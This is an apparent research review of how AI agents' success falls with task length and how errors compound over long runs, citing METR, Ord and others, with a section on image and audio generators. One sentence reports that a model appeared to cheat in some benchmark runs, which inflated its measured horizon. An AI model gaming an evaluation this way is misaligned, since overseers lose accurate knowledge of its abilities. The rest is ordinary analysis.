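The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all these variations, because an error that affects every model equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, they would have finished sooner than the others could, and METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks.

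The finding that agents do worse on longer software tasks still holds, but these caveats make a horizon in hours a rough figure. It is an even rougher guide to everyday work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

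*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

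Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on other benchmarks into horizons far beyond what METR considers reliable. Naam also discusses the objection that researchers may give agents impossible tasks, in which case success rates might stay below 80% even on very short tasks. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain entirely in these ways.

Agents inside OpenAI also seem to succeed less often on longer tasks. According to Naam's comparison, they succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks of around 12 minutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The decline resembles the one on METR's tasks but starts at much shorter task lengths.

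### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR used published scores from nine benchmarks to look for similar patterns in other kinds of work (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*). The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, maths contests and programming. Their horizons for visual computer use, such as operating websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use.

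Poor mouse control was one likely cause of the short horizons on the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicks are probably not the whole explanation.

The comparison also depends on a large assumption, that success at computer use fell with task length about as steeply as in software. METR made this assumption because it had only overall scores for computer use, not scores by task length. It then calculated the horizon that would produce each overall score. The result shows that agents were much worse at computer use, but not that longer computer-use tasks were harder than shorter ones.

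The absolute times are now out of date. METR found that horizons for computer use were doubling about as fast as those for software, but were roughly two years behind. If that gap had stayed the same, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to a horizon of seven to 18 minutes in computer use. This is only an extrapolation, and the gap may have closed or widened. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still described computer use as the skill agents were "weakest at", though it did not measure how far computer use trailed programming.

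METR found other kinds of work in which length mattered little. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video does not necessarily take more steps to answer. A viewer can also skip to the relevant part, so a video's length is a poor measure of how long a person would need to answer.

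On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant relationship with what the client paid. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble the software tasks on which length predicts success well. But a job's price doesn't depend only on its length. A client may also pay more because the job is urgent or because few people know the software.

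METR considered a time horizon meaningful only where task length had a strong enough effect on failure. Its main analysis therefore left out any benchmark where, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) by less than 1.28. This rule was reasonable for a study of time horizons, but it excluded the benchmarks that gave the clearest evidence against length as a predictor.

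### Freelance projects by human working time

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the common view that agents fail more often on longer jobs, because it covers many kinds of commissioned work and records the hours professionals spent on each project. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by those hours and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The success rates were flat or rose slightly as the hours increased.

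The Center concluded that time horizons do not work for this kind of mixture. A model whose success rate stays around 16% at every length never crosses 50%, so it has no 50% horizon. If the rate rises with length, the calculation gives a meaningless result, because it would imply that the model becomes reliable only on longer jobs.

The result covers a limited range of lengths. The Center reports that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Given the median of 11.5 hours and the mean of 28.9, about two-thirds of the projects would take between three and 45 hours, and only about 4% would take less than an hour. METR's tasks, by contrast, range from seconds to 30 hours. The index is useful for comparing an afternoon's work with a week's, but it provides very little evidence about whether a five-minute job is easier than either.

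The number of successes is also small. Suppose Claude Fable 5's 38 successes are spread evenly over the 240 projects, and the 200 or so projects with known hours are split into four equal groups by length. Each group of 50 would contain about eight successes, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 8% to 29%. GPT-5.5 would have about three successes per group and an interval of about 2% to 16%. With intervals this wide, the measured rates could easily look flat, or even rise with length, when the true rate was falling gently.

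A steep fall would be harder to miss. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If Fable 5's success on freelance projects fell that steeply, it would complete roughly 23 of the 100 shorter projects and 9 of the 100 longer ones. With a fall that large, chance would produce a flat or rising line less than 1% of the time. So the index is fairly good evidence against a decline as steep as the one in software, at least for the mixture of projects as a whole. The similar lines for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 add less evidence than they seem to, because all three models attempted the same projects and may have succeeded on many of the same ones.

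Errors in the hours make the evidence somewhat weaker. METR usually averages the times of several people, but the index relies on one professional's report for each project, and that figure is often rounded. A slow freelancer can take ten hours longer on a job that is no harder for an agent. If freelancers' times vary as much as those of METR's professionals, the errors alone would flatten the slope by about a third. The errors in the index may be larger, because its hours are reported by the freelancers, while METR times people as they work.

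### How mixing kinds of work can hide a decline

The overall success rate can also rise with project length even when the rate for each kind of work falls. This table shows how, using invented numbers for an agent that attempts 200 projects, half of them coding and half 3D animation.

| Invented example | Under 12 hours | 12 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) | 20 of 80 succeed (25%) |
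| 3D animation | 4 of 80 succeed (5%) | 0 of 20 succeed (0%) |
| All projects | 12 of 100 succeed (12%) | 20 of 100 succeed (20%) |

In this example the agent does worse on longer jobs in both kinds of work. But its overall success rate rises from 12% on short jobs to 20% on long ones, because most of the long jobs are coding, which it does fairly well, and most of the short ones are animation, which it does badly. This is called Simpson's paradox. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that longer jobs were easier for the agent.

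Whether this happens in the Remote Labor Index depends on which kinds of work take longest. The Center's examples fit the pattern. Coding and digital art take people a long time but current models do them quickly, whereas agents still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly. If the index has many projects like these, the mixture could easily hide a decline in success on longer projects within each kind of work.

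Other projects suggest the opposite. The earbuds animation was a long job in a medium where agents have struggled. Logos and sound effects, which agents often get right, are probably among the quicker jobs. If easy work is usually short, mixing it with the rest would make long jobs look harder than they are. The flat line would then be even stronger evidence that length matters little.

The Center could settle this by publishing success rates broken down by both kind of work and length, though one round of results would not be enough. The index has 23 categories, so Fable 5's 38 successes average fewer than two per category. A convincing test would need many more projects of each kind, including some that take minutes.

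On current evidence, length predicts success well within software but poorly across different kinds of work. A longer software task usually has more steps of the same kind, and each step is another chance to fail. If every step were equally likely to fail, the success rate would fall steadily as tasks got longer. Length may also predict success within 3D animation or architecture, but nobody has shown this with data like METR's.

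The time a job takes a person partly reflects what is slow for people, so an hour of human work does not represent the same difficulty for AI in every field. An illustrator needs hours to paint a detailed background because a hand can make only one brushstroke at a time, a limit that image generators don't have. A trained musician can write down a short tune almost as soon as she hears it, but the recorded time leaves out her years of practice. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

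An agent's success can depend heavily on the kind of work, even within one company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Length could explain some of that difference if the coding tasks were longer. But a software team could not safely assume that an agent that monitors training runs well for two hours can also write two hours' worth of inference code, and a design studio could infer even less from either result about how an agent would do on a two-hour animation task.

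## How do errors add up over a long run?

A longer task usually gives an agent more chances to go wrong. The simplest model treats a run as *n* steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 37% of 100-step runs. An agent that gets 99.9% right would complete about 90%.

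*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that an agent can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps at a given success rate *s*. For a 50% success rate, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. The more accurate agent could complete runs ten times as long, but it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, which could look like a sign that progress is running out.

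An agent can gain as much by repairing its errors as by making fewer of them. Suppose it gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an unrepaired error, so it completes about 90% of 100-step runs instead of 37%.

Catching errors early also helps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 270 steps, to complete a 100-step job if it checked only the finished job and started again whenever it found an error. If it checked every ten steps and redid only the faulty ten, it would need about 110 steps. Both figures assume that the checks never fail.

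### Where the formula goes wrong

The steps of a real job are rarely equally difficult. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of success on each of 99 steps and a 50% chance on the remaining one. It would complete the job about 45% of the time, and making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise that only to 50%. The engagement ring Claude Fable 5 made, which was convincing except for its crude prongs, may be a case like this.

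The formula also treats every error as fatal. Many errors do no lasting harm, such as a mistyped command that the agent corrects after seeing an error message. But a wrong measurement in a floor plan produces no error message, so the agent may build on it for hours. Reliability therefore depends on how often the agent makes errors that it doesn't repair and that a client would mind.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent, and dropping it can make long runs look better or worse. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine jobs out of ten, but gets 10% of its steps wrong on the tenth because it lacks a necessary skill. Its average accuracy is 99%, yet it completes 90% of 100-step jobs, because nearly all its errors fall on the same few jobs. But if one error makes the next more likely, an agent can do very well in its first few steps and then fail much sooner than those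 steps would suggest. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work.

### The half-life proposal

An agent's steps are difficult to count, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of a task by the time a person would need to do it. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate would then fall with task length the way radioactive atoms decay, with a half-life equal to the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon.

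If an agent's half-life is *h*, it succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how long tasks can be at any other success rate *s*:

*t* = *h* × ln(*s*)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is about 0.32. If three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51%. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so an agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than two minutes.

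Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error of the curve's prediction.

Other models also fell short of the predicted 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which means ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 27 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The gap is still there in METR's estimates for models released in 2026:

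| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | Estimated 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 1 h 50 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.26 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 |

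OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, has no firm ratio because METR (2026) found that its horizon depended heavily on the scoring of runs in which the model appeared to cheat. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The low ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because a few careless failures on very short tasks can lower them. When METR refitted Opus 4.6's curve without those failures, the ratio rose to about 0.23, much closer to 0.32 but still below it.

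Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates were flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, which is a separate reason to doubt a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on about 93% of three-minute tasks and only 56% of 25-minute ones.

The half-life model fits freelance projects far worse. If Fable 5 had a 16% chance of completing a project of the Remote Labor Index's median length, 11.5 hours, and the failure rate per human hour were constant, it would complete about 62% of three-hour projects and fewer than one in a thousand 45-hour projects. The index's results show no such fall, and the difference is too large to be due to small samples, so a constant failure rate can't explain why agents fail these projects. Ord proposed the model only for METR's software tasks and said that it might not apply elsewhere.

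### Does an agent become safer as it works?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a slightly more general curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is

exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here *λ* sets the overall time scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when *k* = 1, which gives the half-life model. It falls when *k* is below 1 and rises when *k* is above 1. *k* was mostly about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

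A *k* of 0.6 gives a ratio of about 0.15 between the 80% and 50% horizons, which is much closer to METR's figures than the half-life model's 0.32. But it also makes the 99% horizon much shorter, at about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under the half-life model.

Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord gives an example in which the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

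People's success rates seem to fall more slowly than agents' on very long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord (2025) gave the half-life prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so it should be about 0.4%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. The slower decline could also arise because the data combine people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

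Mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce the same pattern for AI. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. About 27% of its runs fail in the first hour. Of the runs still going after four hours, only about 7% fail in the fifth. The agent's failure rate on each task stays constant, but the overall rate falls because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed.

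*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a METR curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task whenever the model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Three of the four models in the table meet this condition.

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For several leading models, the rates appeared to rise. But in the newer of METR's two data sets, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on that.

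### Errors that lead to more errors

To isolate how errors accumulate, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of the first group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant 99% accuracy would take 69 turns to reach that point. The models' per-turn accuracy fell as the run went on.

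To find out why, the team rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the conversation alone reduced their accuracy. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. The team calls this effect self-conditioning.

Larger models were more accurate over long runs but no better at handling earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, yet their accuracy also fell as the team added mistakes to the history. This is likely because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a long series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is more probable.

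Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering, did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This may be because their training rewards correct results and not just probable text. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have treated each turn as a new problem.

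Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The team measured the longest list of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, managed no more than six, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers is simple, and the steps can be done in any order, so the team repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, in which order matters. Models could not reliably multiply even two matrices without reasoning, which again helped a great deal.

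Real agents can also get stuck repeating their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and found that agents kept repeating earlier errors in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text version of household chores. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products.

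These percentages are less reliable than the running-total results because the team judged each case by reading it and could not rewrite the history to see whether the agent would have recovered. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it can't produce a better one, regardless of what its earlier messages contain.

One remedy was to delete the older part of the conversation. This improved results on the running total, where the model needs only the latest sum. On a design project, though, it might delete the only record of the client's measurements.

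### Lost context and early wrong assumptions

In one failure of this kind from the ALFWorld records, an agent's notes on its progress left out which objects it had visited, what it had done there and what it had found. Its later notes followed the same pattern, so it had no record of what remained to be done. Coding agents face a similar risk when their software shortens a long history to fit the context window. If the agent then guesses wrongly at a missing detail, a reviewer may see no sign that the right answer was once in the context.

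A model can also make worse use of information it still has. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic, where each step multiplies a number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from another. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain, so the first 24 calculations were the same in both, but the longer chain came with longer lists.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another open model, did the same test with chains of 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chain. The first part of a long job can therefore be harder than the same work done on its own, and the simple formula doesn't allow for this.

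Longer lists caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually study long-context problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short chain. Splitting a long job may therefore help, provided the value passed from one part to the next is correct. Both models are much weaker than the best current agents, and neither used tools, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real project.

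An early wrong assumption can also make the final result unusable, even if the agent does almost every step correctly. In the running-total task, a wrong sum at turn 3 makes every later total wrong unless the model makes up for the error, even if every later addition is correct. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored individual steps separately from the whole run.

This kind of error could occur at many points in the apartment redesign. If an agent misreads one wall on the scanned drawing, it may put the wrong length into six furniture layouts, the lighting plan and the 3D model. The files would all agree with each other, so someone would have to check them against the drawing to find the mistake.

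An agent may also notice that something has failed and blame the wrong cause. Sinha and colleagues looked for this pattern, among others, in the failed runs. Suppose a render comes out dark because a wall blocks the window. If the agent decides the lamps are too weak, it may spend many steps adjusting them. Each adjustment could be technically correct, so counting wrong steps would miss most of the damage.

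### Why longer runs fail in less predictable ways

Some failures are the same on every run, while others change each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two separately. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is measured as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

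Suppose a programming task has ten automatic tests and an agent fails one of them on every run. If it always fails the same test, all the error is bias and the incoherence is 0%. If the failed test is random on each run, each test fails 10% of the time. The squared bias is then 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 90%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, all with reasoning, on various combinations of science questions, safety questions and SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that varied from run to run.

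Harder tasks tend to take longer, which could have explained the result, so the team also split runs of the same task into those with more actions than the median and those with fewer. On SWE-bench the longer runs were clearly more incoherent, although average scores in the two groups were similar. Task difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The comparison doesn't prove that extra actions cause the incoherence, because an agent that has gone wrong in an unusual way may need more actions to finish.

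These results are compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's runs on the same task usually all pass or all fail. In the example with ten tests, the agent fails the task every time, so its pass-or-fail score is consistent even when the fault is different on each run. Rerunning that agent would not produce a clean result, and a developer would have no single bug to fix.

As the Qwen3 models got bigger, their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was unpredictable.

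Letting models reason more reduced incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced it much more, but an agent often can't do this with actions. For example, once it has sent an email to a client, it can't average that email with other versions.

### What newer models have changed

The biggest improvement is in the basic failure rate. The half-life model, taken at face value, implies that Claude Opus 4.6 fails about 180 times less often per minute of human work than GPT-4 did in 2023.

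Newer models also recover better from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model. GPT-4 was more likely to repeat an action that had not worked, while the later model was much better at adapting. But agents still had trouble when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information they had not been given.

Reasoning seems to have reduced self-conditioning, at least on simple tasks. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so a wrong answer early in a run is probably less likely to lead to more like it than it was in early 2025. But Sinha and colleagues showed this reduction directly only for the Qwen3 models, on a task with no tools or files.

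Other weaknesses have changed less. Ord notes that *k* stayed near 0.6 as models improved, so success rates still fell with length in much the same pattern, but over longer tasks. The models that Hägele and colleagues tested used reasoning but still became less consistent over long runs. Those models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the agents Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2026.

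## Why can image, audio and design tools succeed in one attempt, and where do they stop?

Image generators also work in many steps, but small errors in those steps rarely spoil the result. If a generator built a picture from 1,024 pieces and got each one right 99% of the time, the simple formula for compounding errors would give it a 0.003% chance of a perfect picture. Generators routinely make usable pictures because many variations are acceptable, such as a slightly different leaf. Small errors become a problem when the client needs one particular result.

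### How a generator makes a whole picture or sound

Many current image generators use diffusion or a closely related method called flow matching, both of which turn random noise into a picture. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such generator, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A language model that can also process images converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A diffusion transformer uses these numbers to turn noise into a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, then converts this version into the full image.

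The autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture 16-fold and stores 64 numbers for each position. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 positions, or about a million numbers instead of 12.6 million. During training, the software mixes a compressed picture *x* with random noise *ξ*:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tξ*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a caption. In flow matching, it learns to predict *ξ* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

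Suppose one of the million numbers is 0.8 in the picture and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway between them it is 0.2, and the direction is −1.2. Subtracting half of that direction from 0.2 gives 0.8 again. A new picture has no original to recover, so the generator's first predictions are a blurry average of many pictures that would suit the prompt, and the picture becomes more definite with each step.

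The full Qwen model takes 40 steps, and each one revises the entire picture, so later steps can correct earlier ones. The Qwen Team trained another version that takes four steps, and its sample pictures look about as good. The generator's steps all refine one answer, whereas many of an agent's steps are separate decisions, so an agent building a 3D model could hardly skip nine-tenths of them.

Sound generators work in much the same way. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that compresses each second of stereo sound into about 11 sets of 256 numbers, then refines the whole recording at once. On a data-centre processor, the largest version produces up to 6 minutes and 20 seconds of sound in less than two seconds. Video generators of this type also refine all the frames of a short clip together.

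Other generators work token by token, like a language model writing text. In the standard method, which *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) sets out, an encoder divides a picture into a grid and replaces each cell with the nearest entry in a fixed list of visual patterns. The model then learns to predict each entry, or token, from the ones before it:

*p*(*z*₁, …, *z*_N) = *p*(*z*₁) × *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × … × *p*(*z*_N | *z*₁, …, *z*_N₋₁)

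A decoder turns the finished list of tokens into pixels. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, but in use it has only the tokens it has generated, so an early mistake can lead to others. Some newer models take fewer steps by predicting a coarse version of the whole picture and then finer ones, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

With any of these methods, all the steps happen inside a single request, so the user's job needs no chain of agent decisions.

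Some generators now plan before they draw, which makes the distinction between a generator and an agent less clear. The Qwen Team added a language model that expands a short prompt into a detailed description of the layout, lighting and style. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, reasons before drawing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Paying users can also have it search the web and make several images at once. But the user still writes one request and doesn't have to manage these steps.

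### Why the first attempt is often good enough

Image, audio and design tools can probably succeed in one attempt partly because they learn from huge amounts of finished work. The Qwen Team trained its model on posters and slides as well as photographs. As training went on, the team removed blurry, damaged and unattractive pictures, and people helped choose the final set. The team then used human preferences to train the model further. For sound effects, *Woosh* (2026) reports that the developers' best-sounding version learned only from studio-quality licensed recordings. These choices suggest that developers believe polished examples improve results, but a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

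Generators also benefit from loose requests because many different pictures can satisfy them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison with professionals in *DesignTaste*. They wrote a brief for each of 403 award-winning designs, leaving the design's appearance open, and had six image models produce one image per brief. An AI judge then scored the models' images and the winning designs in a blind comparison.

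The model ArtArk averaged 79.6 out of 100 on posters, compared with 78.3 for the award winners. It also scored slightly higher than the winners in the other categories, which included packaging and books. The other five models scored lower than the winners on average, but often not by much. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 (the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0) matched or beat the winner on 135 of the 303 tasks from outside the poster competition.

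These results probably overstate the models' ability. No designer judged the work, and the benchmark's code is in an online account named after ArtArk, the top-scoring model. The judge also received only the first picture on each winner's award page, which could be a detail or a still from a film. In one case it gave an award-winning Squarespace advertisement 65 and ArtArk's version 87, so it may simply score work differently from the people who gave the awards.

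On posters, all six models scored 6 to 13 points higher than the winners on visual organisation, but 6 to 16 points lower on originality. A model that has learned from many finished posters might well be good at conventional layouts and less good at new ideas. The lower originality may not matter to a small business that needs a tidy flyer.

In a similar blind test of music in *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners chose the more realistic-sounding song from each pair, and several AI systems got higher ratings than human composers. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to pick out the AI song from a pair, which they did more reliably when the two songs were similar. Neither test shows that a song would meet a client's brief, since sounding human is a much looser requirement than having the right tempo and instruments.

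A third reason is that a one-shot task doesn't require keeping track of earlier work, such as what a character wore in the last picture or which file contains the current logo. Tests on video support this explanation, because generators do worse when several outputs have to match.

Finally, a client can see or hear many faults immediately and try again with little effort. This makes generators useful even when they fail fairly often, but it doesn't explain why the first attempt is good. It also doesn't help with hidden faults. A sound effect has few of these, but a chart can look excellent and still contain the wrong number.

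No study cleanly separates these four reasons. Training on finished work probably explains most of the quality, and loose requests explain why small errors do little harm.

### Exact text and dimensions

An image generator has much less room for error when drawing text than when drawing a leaf. The Qwen Team reports that current models distort and omit more characters as the text gets longer. If a generator drew each character correctly 99.5% of the time, it would get a 20-character slogan right about 90% of the time but a 400-character notice only about 13% of the time.

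Compression is part of the problem because it removes some detail from small letters before the generator draws anything. When the Qwen Team increased the compression from 8-fold to 16-fold, the average squared error in reconstructed text images became roughly 2.4 times as large, although ordinary photographs came out about as well as before.

*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks built from real design templates. In one task, two image generators were given 100 briefs that included the required wording. Text-recognition software correctly read only about three-quarters of that wording in images from the better generator, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, though the software may have misread some decorative lettering. The test compares models with each other and with the original templates, but not with a designer given the same brief.

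Models differ greatly in how well they control such details. *BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on slides, posters, charts, web pages and scientific figures, but did not compare them with professionals. In March 2026, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 76.7 on the harder checks and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 35.9. An image lost 20 points for each of the ten hard checks it failed, so five failures brought its score to zero. On average, Google's model therefore failed a little over one check in ten, and OpenAI's failed at least three.

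GPT-Image-1.5 is now two generations old. But according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's successor, Images 2.0, could still struggle with origami instructions and other tasks that depend on precise physical structure, and advised that diagram labels might need human review.

Dimensions are harder still, because a generated picture has a size in pixels but no scale. In a generated floor plan, the label "3.2 m" is only a drawing of those characters, and the wall beside it could be any length. Even changing a layout's shape can introduce errors. Deganutti and colleagues had two generators turn 13 tall layouts into square ones. GPT-Image-1.5 kept the text correct in all 13 but preserved all the main visual elements in only three. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image preserved the elements every time and got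 the text right in 12. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a generator can meet one requirement every time and still produce an unusable layout.

### Changing one element and nothing else

Many small edits affect more than one part of a picture. Suppose a dashboard colours every reading above 80 as a warning and shows a count of two warnings, for readings of 86 and 95. If the client raises the threshold to 90, the 86 must lose its warning colour and the count must fall to one. The readings must stay the same.

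In *Pixels or Code?*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 1,573 edits of this sort on charts, diagrams and web pages. Each system received only a picture and a short instruction. Some edited the picture directly, while others wrote code that drew a new version. An AI judge checked the requested change, any other changes it required, and the parts that should have stayed the same. The study compares AI systems only with each other.

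| System | Requested changes made | Dependent changes made | Other content preserved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, editing the picture | 73.0% | 52.7% | 91.6% | 154 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 80.6% | 66.4% | 92.5% | 300 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent in Codex | 82.5% | 69.8% | 95.7% | 810 seconds |

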